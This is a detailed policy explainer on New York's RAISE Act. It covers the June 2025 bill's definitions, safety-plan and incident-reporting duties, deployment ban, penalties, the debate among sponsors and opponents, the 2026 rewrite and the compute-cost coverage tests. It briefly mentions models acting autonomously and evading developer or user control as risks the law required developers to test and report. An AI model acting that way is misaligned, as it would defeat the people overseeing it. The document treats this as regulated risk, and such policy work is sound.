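# New York's RAISE Act as passed in June 2025: coverage, deployment ban and penalties

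## What New York's legislature passed in June 2025

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law for companies that develop the largest and most expensive artificial intelligence models. Both houses of the state legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. That version required these developers to write and publish a safety plan, report dangerous incidents to the state within 72 hours, and hold back any model whose deployment would create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it, which they did. The rewritten law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the same name and place in the statute book but drops the ban on deployment.

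In June 2025, both houses of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, as S6953-B in the Senate and A6453-B in the Assembly. An amending bill replaced that version in 2026.

### Models, training runs and civil penalties

The AI models at issue are computer programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Engineers start with more or less random weights, give the program text, images or other data, and have it predict a part of the data that it has not yet seen. They measure the error and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A training run is the whole computation, in which these steps are repeated an enormous number of times. "Frontier model" is the industry's name for a model near the limit of what anyone can build at the time, such as the systems behind the best-known chatbots.

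New York's legislators set a threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run and added tests of cost. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, mostly a multiplication or an addition. The total is a rough measure of scale, because a larger model or a larger body of data needs more operations. A developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Computers that together perform 10^20 operations a second would reach the threshold in about eleven and a half days, and at a hundredth of that speed they would need more than three years. The total doesn't directly measure what a model can do or whether it is dangerous.

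The act gave the state attorney general the power to enforce it by suing in the state's name. The main sanction was a civil penalty, which a court orders a violator to pay to the government, not to the people the violation hurt. Because the penalty results from a civil lawsuit and not a prosecution, it carries no prison time or criminal record.

### From SB 1047 to the vote of 12 June

Commentators often describe the New York bill as the successor to SB 1047, a much-publicised California AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in September 2024, as Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* notes. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reports that critics of measures like California's argued they could harm innovation or overlook context, for example where a smaller company uses generative AI in a high-risk setting. The point about context applies to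 the New York bill too, because its drafters chose whom to regulate by the scale and cost of training, regardless of the setting in which a customer uses the model.

Two Democrats from New York City, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores introduced it in the Assembly on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on 27 March with twelve co-sponsors. The sponsors amended the Senate bill twice in June. According to the list of actions in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, the second amended version (the "B" in the bill's number) appeared on 9 June, and three days later the bill left committee, passed the Senate and went to the Assembly. The Assembly substituted it for its own copy so that both houses would vote on the same text.

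According to Longterm Wiki, the Senate passed the bill 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. The site is unofficial, and the same entry wrongly places the later amendments before the governor's signature, so the exact tallies are less certain than the date. If they are even roughly right, the bill had support well beyond one party.

### Article 44-B, section by section

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) adds Article 44-B to the state's General Business Law, with six sections numbered 1420 to 1425. The bill is five printed pages long.

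Most arguments about the act depend on the fourteen definitions in Section 1420. A "large developer", the only kind of company with duties under the article, meant one that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. To "deploy" a model meant to use it or make it foreseeably available to others, except to train, develop or evaluate it or to comply with the law. "Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

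The bill defined a "safety and security protocol" as a developer's written plan, which had to describe reasonable protections against critical harm and cybersecurity measures able to reduce the risk of theft or misuse by sophisticated attackers. The plan also had to explain in detail how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. The tests had to consider whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model, and whether it could evade the control of its developer or user. The developer also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance.

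The other is the "safety incident". A known case of critical harm always counted. So did four lesser kinds of event, but only where they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- theft, leak or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control;
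- unauthorised use of a model.

The qualification excludes many incidents. If a stranger guesses a customer's password and chats with a model, that use is unauthorized but would hardly show a greater risk of mass death by itself. Stealing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities probably would, if the thief could then run it without safeguards.

Section 1421 is the core of the article. It imposed seven duties on a large developer, the first three of them before deployment:

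1. The developer had to put a written safety and security protocol into effect, publish it with permitted redactions, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.
2. It had to record its tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure, and keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.
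3. It had to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
4. It could not deploy a frontier model at all if doing so would create such a risk.
5. It had to review the protocol every year in the light of its models' capabilities and of industry practice, and publish it again after any material change.
6. It had to report each safety incident to the same two state bodies within 72 hours.
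7. It could not knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents that the section called for.

The 72 hours ran from when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. A company whose security staff found convincing signs of stolen weights at 9 a.m. on a Monday would have had until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report it, even if the investigation was still open. The report could be short, but it had to give the date, the reasons the event qualified and a plain statement of what had happened.

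Publication had limits. In the public copy a developer could black out trade secrets, confidential information, private data about employees or customers, and details whose release would endanger public safety. State officials could ask for a far fuller version, in which only federal law justified redactions. (The clause that gives them access names the attorney general twice, which looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.)

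Section 1421 has "transparency requirements" in its heading, and most of the duties it lists fit that description. The duty to have safeguards and the ban on deployment are exceptions, because they govern what a developer does with a model rather than what it records or discloses. Even so, the act created no licensing system, so no official had to approve a protocol or a model before release. The developer judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could dispute that judgement in court.

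Under section 1422, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty based on the severity of the violation, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a developer to do or stop doing something (injunctive relief), or to rule on what the law requires (declaratory relief). Private citizens could not sue under the article, and a developer could still argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

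Section 1423 added the new duties to any that other laws imposed. Section 1424 limited the article to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Section 1425 kept the rest of the article in force if a court struck down one of its clauses. Under a closing provision outside Article 44-B, the act would take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law.

### The signature and the 2026 rewrite

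Six months passed between the vote and the signature. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that, under a long-standing arrangement, New York lawmakers normally keep a bill until the governor asks for it, and the governor can wait until the end of the year to request a controversial one. During the delay, in September 2025, California enacted a second and different frontier-model bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which gave Governor Hochul a model to copy.

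Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June 2025 text on 19 December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that her signing memo made her approval conditional on an agreement with lawmakers to adopt "chapter amendments". New York calls an enacted law a chapter, and a chapter amendment is a second law that changes the first soon after the governor signs it. Such amendments are common. Six of the eleven laws in the New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026), which covers March 2026, appear with a second chapter from early 2026.

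The agreement went well beyond clarifying the RAISE Act. The rewrite, New York State Assembly print A9449, repeals Article 44-B and replaces it with a new ten-section article, much of it close to California's wording. A revenue test replaces the spending test for large developers, the maximum penalties fall to a tenth of their previous level, and an office within the Department of Financial Services receives the incident reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists three changes, to scope, penalties and starting date, and describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. That description is fair, but it leaves out the deployment ban, which has no counterpart in A9449.

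Legislators introduced the rewrite on 6 January 2026, it passed the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine and Cooley give the same signing date.

On a plain reading, the June 2025 text was in force from 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after 19 December 2025, until Hochul signed the rewrite on 27 March. The rewrite moves the start of the 2025 act to 1 January 2027, but it makes that change effective "immediately", with no wording to backdate it.

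The other evidence is weaker. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a policy tracker entry, lists the act as entering into force on 19 March. The law firm Alston & Bird had given the same date, though both may simply have counted ninety days from the signature. The Assembly's March list suggests otherwise, since it shows three other laws taking effect on 19 March and omits the RAISE Act, but the list may be selective, or its compilers may have expected the rewrite to arrive in time. The New York State Senate's official statute page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), now shows only the new article, with a note that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

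The answer depends on the wording of the two acts, not on any official declaration. It matters little in practice, because a developer had at most eight days to break the June 2025 text, and the rewrite has no clause about conduct during those days. Neither version has applied since 27 March 2026, because the repeal of the old article and the new article both take effect on 1 January 2027.

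## What supporters and opponents wanted from the law

The RAISE Act's sponsors wanted to turn promises that leading AI companies had already made into legal duties. Some of their allies thought the text passed in June 2025, which a 2026 rewrite replaced, did this too timidly. Other critics accepted a duty to publish safety plans but disliked the wording, while trade associations and investors opposed state rules on AI models in general. Some of the criticism concerns clauses that never became law because the June amendments had removed them.

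### The three prints

The two June amendments left three versions, or prints, of the bill. The New York State Senate's *A. 6453* is the first print, from March 2025. Print A, which the Senate also publishes and PolicyRisk dates to 3 June, changed the penalties but kept the outside audits and whistleblower protection. Print B, the version that passed, removed both.

| | First print (March) | Print A (3 June) | Print B (9 June, passed 12 June) |
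|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit by an outside party | Yes | Yes | No |
| Section protecting employees who report risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety plan before a company's first qualifying training run | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of what the developer's frontier models cost to train | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| Limit to models developed, deployed or operating in New York | No | Yes | Yes |

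Objections to audits therefore apply to the first print and print A, and objections to fines based on computing costs apply only to the first print.

### The sponsors' case for a legal minimum

According to *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Bores saw the bill largely as a way to write into law the safety commitments that several large AI companies had made publicly during the Biden administration and at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. These included safety plans and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before its release. Bores said that the companies' later behaviour "didn't add up to those commitments" and that his bill held them "to even less than what they promised". In *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer,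 he said that companies had skipped the right safety checks and released models without a public safety card, the document in which a developer describes its tests.

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores blames competition for shorter testing of AI models. He imagines a company that spends six months testing a model while a rival spends three and launches first. The slower company loses customers, so it tests its next model for three months, and later ones for two and then one. Both companies might prefer to test for longer if the other did too, but neither can make the other do so, and a company that keeps a promise its rival breaks is at a disadvantage. A legal minimum helps because the rival has to meet it as well.

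The figures of six and three months are illustrative. Bores adds that laboratories are already shortening their safety evaluations, but he names no company and gives no numbers, so his article explains how a race could weaken testing better than it shows how far this had happened.

Bores cites New York's cybersecurity rules as evidence that a minimum standard can work. The state set requirements for financial institutions in 2017, and the SHIELD Act of 2019 imposed data-security duties on any business that handles New Yorkers' information. Companies must run a security programme, document it and notify the authorities of breaches, and the attorney general has won lawsuits and settlements against some that failed to comply. Bores observes that Wall Street did not move to Delaware, which is a fair answer to the warning that regulated firms will leave. The cybersecurity rules are weaker evidence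 that the same method would make AI safer, because data breaches are common and security staff know a good deal about what prevents them, while nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that help to kill a hundred people.

Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared a powerful AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags. He pointed out that no law required the plans that companies had promised, and argued that requiring them would leave no company with a reason to cut corners. As evidence of danger, he cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat and was close to being able to help novices. A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate such a finding. But the part about novices was a forecast, and most of the sponsors' case rests on forecasts of this kind.

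The sponsors and their allies also presented the bill as narrow. *AI Safety Newsletter #57*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, describes the bill's exemptions as a way to put the legal burden on the few firms capable of creating catastrophic harm. Encode, an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, argued that startups would benefit because they build products on other companies' models and would have more reason to trust those models. According to Transformer, labour groups, some startups and investors, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also backed the bill.

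There is some tension between requiring little of companies and expecting a lot from the law. The sponsors respond that a minimum standard matters most for a company that would otherwise fall below it. If every developer kept its promises, the act would impose little burden and achieve little. Its value depends on whether at least one developer is tempted to break its promises and whether the attorney general can tell when one does.

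### The poll that found 84% support

Supporters often cited a poll in which 84% of registered voters in New York backed the RAISE Act and 8% opposed it. The polling firm Beacon Research interviewed 1,002 voters online between 15 and 20 May 2025, and its head reported the results in *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025). Support was 87% among Democrats, 82% among Republicans and 71% among unaffiliated voters. Shelter gives a credibility interval of 3.5 points either way for the whole sample.

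The article ran on 9 June under the label "sponsored content". It doesn't name a client for the poll or print the question. Shelter describes the bill as requiring companies to test the most advanced systems for catastrophic risks, such as disruption of the power grid, and to adopt reasonable safeguards if the tests reveal serious threats. If interviewers used similar words, many people would have found it hard to oppose the bill. Also, only the first version of the bill, which included audits and a whistleblower section, was in print during the interviews.

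Few voters can have known the bill well in May, so the 92% who gave an opinion for or against it were probably reacting to a description. The poll is decent evidence that New Yorkers of both parties like the idea of safety testing for powerful AI, but poor evidence of their views on the disputed clauses. Shelter also reported that 64% would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the bill. Legislators had reason to discount that figure, because voters tend to give an issue more weight when asked about it on its own than when they vote.

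### Supporters who thought it too weak

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and strongly supported the bill, called it insufficient on its own but an important improvement over no law. He thought the drafters had gone out of their way to avoid burdening developers. A developer could choose its own safeguards, and one that already published a safety plan would mostly have to add a description of the tests it meant to run. He expected the benefit to come from publication, since outsiders could then criticise a poor plan and press the company to improve it.

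That makes the loss of the audits important, because an audit checks whether a company followed its published plan. Under the first print, a large developer would have had to hire an outside party every year to examine its compliance. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, assessed the company's internal controls, listed any failures and signed the report, which the developer would then have published with redactions and sent to the state. Print B removed this requirement, so nobody outside the company had a routine duty to check its compliance.

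MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) attributes the change to concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits. But it also notes that, days after the vote, a working group convened by California's governor recommended third-party assessment in its final report on frontier AI, as a way to align commercial incentives with public welfare.

One of the sponsors, Gounardes, has since tried to restore the idea. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May 2026 as an amendment to the rewritten law, would require an annual report from a "third party verifier" on whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could not make the verifier's pay depend on the result. Until 2029 it could choose any verifier with which it had no financial ties, and after that only one that the state had accredited. The delay partly answers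 the objection that there were too few qualified auditors for the 2025 audits, because it gives the state and the industry time to produce more.

The deleted section on employees would have barred a developer and its contractors from retaliating against anyone who warned the company or the attorney general of an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe in the risk but wouldn't have had to show that the company had broken a law. A developer that retaliated could have owed the employee up to $10,000. A month before the vote, Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) reported that whistleblower advocates thought the country also needed a federal law, even with this section in the bill.

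Bores answered, in a statement quoted by MultiState, that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the section. If he is right, print B removed little more than a reminder of existing law. But the deleted text gives some reason for doubt. Its drafters took the Labor Law's general definition of an employee and added contractors, unpaid advisers who work on catastrophic risk, and corporate officers, so they probably did not think the existing definition plainly included all of these people. The advisers are the most likely to lose protection, and a developer may well ask people in that position to judge whether a model is dangerous.

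Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies and startups wanted the RAISE Act to be more like SB 53, California's September 2025 law. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so companies that objected to the RAISE Act did not necessarily object to whistleblower protections.

### Transparency, but not this text

Soon after the vote, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, posted a social-media thread objecting to the bill as passed. Anthropic took no official position on the bill, but Clark said the company had given the sponsors feedback and still had concerns despite improvements.

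Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that he found some key definitions overly broad or unclear and saw a real risk to smaller companies. He feared that the state could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations. He also objected that a developer might get no chance to correct a deficient plan before enforcement began. He thought state bills should deal narrowly with transparency and avoid being too prescriptive, but he would prefer a single national rule.

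Clark's argument about incident reports concerned safety as well as cost. He thought the definition of a safety incident was so broad, and the 72-hour deadline so short, that companies would report too much and lose sight of serious problems. The people best able to explain a suspected theft of model weights are also the ones trying to stop it, so reporting could take time from that work. State officials who receive many trivial notices may also miss a serious one.

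Bores replied that New York's financial firms already work to the same deadline for cyber incidents and that the bill asked only for a short first report. Under the bill, the lesser kinds of incident counted only if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The amount of over-reporting would depend on how company lawyers read that phrase. A cautious lawyer will send a two-sentence notice rather than risk a penalty, so Clark had a point about the number of reports, though probably less of one about the burden of each. On fines, Bores answered that only companies spending over $100 million on computing were liable and that courts usually keep the maximum for severe violations.

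The two sides also disagreed more broadly about what a transparency law is for. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act make developers publish safety policies, but Transformer explains that the New York text also set a standard for the protections in them and banned some releases. A company that published a weak plan and followed it could satisfy a pure disclosure law, but under the June 2025 text it could still lose in court because the plan was not good enough. People who trust publicity to improve weak plans will see little need for this extra power and will worry about how a state lawyer might use it. Bores doubted that publicity was enough, since companies had already made public promises and, in his view, broken them.

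Kevin Frazier, a legal commentator who accepted that AI might cause disasters, also opposed the bill. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, summarises his objections:

- the penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones;
- the attorney general would have few resources and might use them badly;
- terms such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous;
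- there might not be enough independent auditors.

Print B had resolved the last of these objections by the time the bill passed. Peter Salib, who describes himself as generally sceptical of AI regulation, accepts that the others have some merit but replies that they apply to almost any law, since every statute contains some vague terms, every regulator has a limited budget, and any fixed fine hurts a small firm more than a large one. He thinks such objections justify rejecting a bill only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to think a legislature will pass it. He saw no sign of a better bill passing Congress. He added that a first state law on catastrophic AI risk could not create a confusing patchwork, because there was nothing yet for it to conflict with.

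He predicted that states would find it easier to copy a good law than to write an incompatible one, and he was partly right, since the 2026 rewrite did copy a law, but it was California's. His claim that no other text was available stopped being true when California's SB 53 gave companies that disliked the New York wording a specific alternative to request.

### Opposition to state rules on models

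The fullest case against the bill is in an undated letter to the leaders of both parties in the legislature, published in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Eight organisations signed it, as did Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute in a personal capacity. The organisations include R Street, a think tank, and the trade groups Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Business Software Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA).

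Opponents mainly argue that the state should act against particular misuses of AI and leave the development of general-purpose models alone. They say a developer cannot foresee everything that strangers will do with such a model, just as a car manufacturer cannot answer for every accident. How far the bill made developers answerable for misuse is a separate question. Opponents also say that AI improves through rapid testing and revision, so requiring a fixed set of documents before each release would slow useful products, and the documents might be out of date by the time a developer finished them. They add that a state proposing a new system of regulation should first show that its benefits exceed its cost, and that the sponsors had not done so.

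Encode replied that governments regulate both the making and the use of dangerous products, such as cars and chemicals. Prosecuting someone who has used AI to build a biological weapon is right but comes too late for the victims. This argument is strong for the disasters that the act covered but weak for ordinary fraud or libel, where courts can compensate people afterwards. Since the act dealt only with very large-scale harm, the dispute is largely about how likely that harm is and whether a developer's precautions would reduce it. The coalition thought the benefits speculative, while Encode relied on expert reports and OpenAI's own warnings.

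The letter is a less reliable guide to the law that passed. Its signatories object to annual audits, which print B removed, and to fines linked to spending on computing, which appear only in the first print. They also object that the bill would reach developers with no direct business ties to New York. The first print had no geographical limit, and print A added a loose one. Their concern that the state might have to approve a model before release fits none of the three prints. They would probably have opposed print B anyway, since their main argument applies to any duty on developers before release.

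Two industry groups, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, called for a veto after the vote, Transformer reported. The Chamber of Progress said that the bill would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, which it numbered at 9,000, and that legislators had rushed it. The claim that they rushed is hard to sustain, because Transformer had first covered the bill in January and Bores says he gave leading companies a draft in 2024 and another that December. In a later letter to Hochul, the Chamber made the more serious point that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today".

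Developers of open-source AI, who publish their models so that others can download and change them, had a separate objection. AI Alliance (2025), an association whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, told legislative leaders on 10 June that the bill's duties were unworkable and would fall hardest on open models. Encode answered that the cybersecurity duties applied only to models within the developer's control and that the bill had no rules on versions altered by others. This was accurate but incomplete, because the testing plan also had to consider whether someone could modify the model dangerously, and a company cannot withdraw its published weights if it later finds that someone could. The alliance was right that open developers would face a harder judgement before release, although supporters would say that they should.

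According to IAPP, the alliance also complained that the bill set no clear standards for a satisfactory safety plan. The coalition, by contrast, had objected in its letter to a rigid framework and fixed criteria. Encode defended the general wording, arguing that detailed technical rules would soon be obsolete and that industry would have opposed those too.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, fought the bill mainly through lobbying. Bores claimed that its representatives were calling New York's members of Congress and urging them to speak out against it. The firm also backs the American Innovators Network. Transformer found in state disclosures and advertising records that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for the year and had spent more than $100,000 since the beginning of June on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills.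 Some of its advertisements warned that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs in the state. Gounardes said he had not seen lobbying so intense since social media companies fought one of his earlier bills. Axios reported that in December, with the bill awaiting Hochul's decision, a political action committee called Leading the Future began running advertisements against Bores in the district where he was running for Congress.

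Many opponents wanted any rules to come from the federal government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and the Senate was considering a revised version when New York's legislature voted. Bores and Gounardes also said they would prefer a federal standard, but they disagreed with their opponents about what a state should do while there was none.

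### Where they really disagreed

Much of the dispute over coverage can be settled by reading the bill's definitions, including whether a startup would ever meet the $100 million test. It is harder to tell whether the costs to a few developers would also affect companies that build on their models, through higher prices or products withheld from New York.

Bores described the deployment ban more narrowly than the bill does. He wrote that companies could not release models that "their own tests" found too dangerous, which would mostly hold a company to its own findings. The clause itself bans any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk and does not mention tests, so it could also apply to a company that had tested badly or drawn the wrong conclusion.

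If the attorney general disputed a developer's judgement, Encode trusted judges to decide what was unreasonable by applying a familiar legal standard. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", a concern similar to Clark and Frazier's.

Opinions on the penalties were the least predictable. Clark thought they could endanger smaller companies, while Mowshowitz pointed out that a fine would not grow with the damage, even if an incident cost billions. Frazier thought the fines might be too low for some developers and too high for others.

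## Which developers were covered: the computing and cost tests

Whether the RAISE Act covered a developer depended on two thresholds in its definitions. The June 2025 text defined a frontier model as an AI model that both was trained with more than 10^26 operations and had a compute cost of more than $100 million. Smaller models distilled from a frontier model had a separate cost threshold of $5 million. Summaries of the bill sometimes omitted the computing test. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, described the bill as applying to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models, whereas MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* gives both thresholds.

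To have any duties as a "large developer", a company needed both a frontier model and over $100 million in total compute costs on such models. A company with even one full-size frontier model automatically met the second condition, because a full-size model had to cost more than $100 million to qualify as a frontier model. The total therefore mattered only to companies whose frontier models were all distilled. For example, a company that had distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have trained a frontier model but still been $94 million short.

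The definition applied only to a company that "has trained" such a model, so a newcomer had no duties while it planned its first big run. The article had no provision for losing the status, so a company that trained one frontier model in 2025 and only small models afterwards would have remained a large developer permanently. It could still have released the small models without a safety plan, because its duties concerned frontier models.

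The tests applied to any kind of AI model, including those that generated video, designed proteins or traded shares. The 2026 rewrite covers only foundation models, which developers train on broad data for general use. The difference had little practical effect in 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, looked for audio, biology and game-playing models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the act's threshold, and found none that a developer had publicly disclosed.

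### Four training runs

The table applies both tests to four invented companies.

| What the company trained | Over 10^26 operations? | Over $100 million? | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 3×10^26 operations, $150 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One model, 2×10^26 operations, $90 million | Yes | No | No |
| Two models, 1.5×10^26 operations and $60 million each | Yes | No | No |
| One model, 5×10^25 operations, $120 million | No | Yes | No |

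The third company has spent $120 million but is not covered, because neither of its models is a frontier model and so neither counts towards the total. It could train ten more at the same price and still have no duties under the act. The fourth company spent a great deal on a fairly small run, perhaps because it used old chips or used them inefficiently. The operations test excludes it however much it spent.

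### What went into the compute cost

"Compute cost" included only the cost of computing for the final training run. Salaries, data licences, small experiments and abandoned runs did not count. A company that abandoned an $80 million run and then completed a $70 million run had a compute cost of $70 million, although it had spent $150 million.

The final training run can be a small part of a developer's computing costs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, based on press reports of documents the company had shown investors. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive model to come from that spending. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts its training cost at slightly below $500 million, less than a tenth of the total.

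A developer had to value its computing at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training started, whatever it had paid. A company that owned its chips, or had negotiated half the list price, had to use the same price as one that rented at the full rate. This prevented some accounting tricks, such as spreading the cost of the hardware over ten years, and gave outsiders a public figure to check against. Because the price was fixed at the start, a fall in prices during training made no difference.

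The developer made the estimate itself, and it only had to be reasonable, so a developer near the cost threshold had some leeway. Cloud companies publish different prices for the same chip, depending on the length of the contract and how soon the customer wants it, and the bill didn't specify which prices to average. Epoch AI used a range of $1.50 to $3 an hour for an H100, the Nvidia chip behind most published estimates of this period. At those prices, a run of 50 million chip-hours would cost $75 million to $150 million. The attorney general could have challenged a low estimate in court, but would have had to show that it was unreasonable.

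The phrase "final training run" raised a harder problem. Developers usually build a modern model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts it with chosen examples and with trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark. If these are separate runs, the last one might cost very little, and hardly any model would qualify. A court would probably have rejected that reading because it defeats the purpose of the definition, and taken the phrase to mean all the computing that directly produced the released model. The question seemed minor when the act was drafted, because pre-training typically used about a hundred times as much computing as post-training, but it became more important as post-training grew. According to Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, the 2026 rewrite counts the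 original run and later modifications together towards 10^26.

### Universities, buyers, governments and fine-tuning

Accredited colleges and universities were exempt to the extent that they were doing academic research. If a university had trained a $150 million model and licensed it to a bank, the exemption would not have covered the licensing business. Neither a company founded by professors nor an unaccredited independent research institute would have been exempt. No university needed the exemption in 2025, because companies had made all 33 models on Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations.

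The act did not cover government bodies, because a large developer had to be a "person". The definition of that term listed individuals, companies, partnerships and others, and ended with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". A federal laboratory could therefore have trained a model of any size without being covered, although a contractor that trained one for the government would still have been a person. The definition also stopped companies from avoiding the cost test by splitting the cost of a run. Two firms that each put $60 million into one run would have been a joint venture, or at least a group acting in concert, and would have counted as one developer.

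A company could also become a large developer without training a model. If a developer transferred all the intellectual property in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the buyer took over the duties. For example, an investment fund that bought a bankrupt laboratory's model would have needed a safety plan before deploying it. A developer that let a cloud company offer its model, or published the weights for anyone to download, kept its rights and therefore its duties. A seller that reserved the right to keep using the model would also have kept the duties. The definition did not prevent a developer from selling a model outright to a shell company with no money, which would have moved the duties to a company unable to pay a penalty.

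The bill had no specific exemption for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually on a small amount of specialised data. A company that fine-tuned someone else's frontier model was not covered because the $100 million threshold counted only the company's own spending. A hospital group that paid $2 million to adapt a model to medical records would have been $98 million short, even if the adapted model was itself a frontier model.

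Coverage was uncertain for a company that took a free model trained with 8×10^25 operations and spent more than $100 million adding 4×10^25 of its own. The June 2025 text had no rule on whether to add the two together. The rewritten law adds them, although Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers under it.

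### What 10^26 operations cost in 2025

The two tests were nearly the same in 2025. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If a large run gets 40% of the peak speed, each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, and 10^26 operations take 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Dividing $100 million by 69 million hours gives $1.44, so the run costs more than $100 million if the published price of a chip-hour is higher than that.

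Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, can be used to check the assumed speed. Epoch AI estimates that the training run took 246 million H100-hours and about 5×10^26 operations, which implies about 5.6×10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 49 million chip-hours and cost $100 million at $2.03 an hour. Epoch AI assumed a rental price between $1.90 and $2.20 for Grok 4, so the drafters' two thresholds were almost equivalent at the going rate. However, the chip-hours come from xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

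| Published price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations at 4×10^14 a second | Cost of 10^26 operations at 5.6×10^14 a second |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $69 million | $49 million |
| $1.50 | $104 million | $74 million |
| $2.00 | $139 million | $98 million |
| $3.00 | $208 million | $148 million |

When the cost in the table is above $100 million, coverage depends on the operations test, because any developer that meets it has already met the cost test. When the cost is below $100 million, coverage depends on the cost test. The cost test therefore becomes the deciding one as computing gets cheaper. At $1 an hour and the lower speed, a developer could perform 1.44×10^26 operations before spending $100 million, and at 50 cents it could perform twice as many. New chips have the same effect, even if they rent for more, as long as their speed rises faster than their price.

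The hypothetical companies in the earlier table fit this pattern. A run of 2×10^26 operations for $90 million implies a price of about 65 cents per chip-hour at the lower speed, well below 2025 prices, so that case would arise only if prices fell. Developers with the largest runs would have stayed covered for much longer, since a run the size of Grok 4's falls below $100 million only at about 41 cents per chip-hour.

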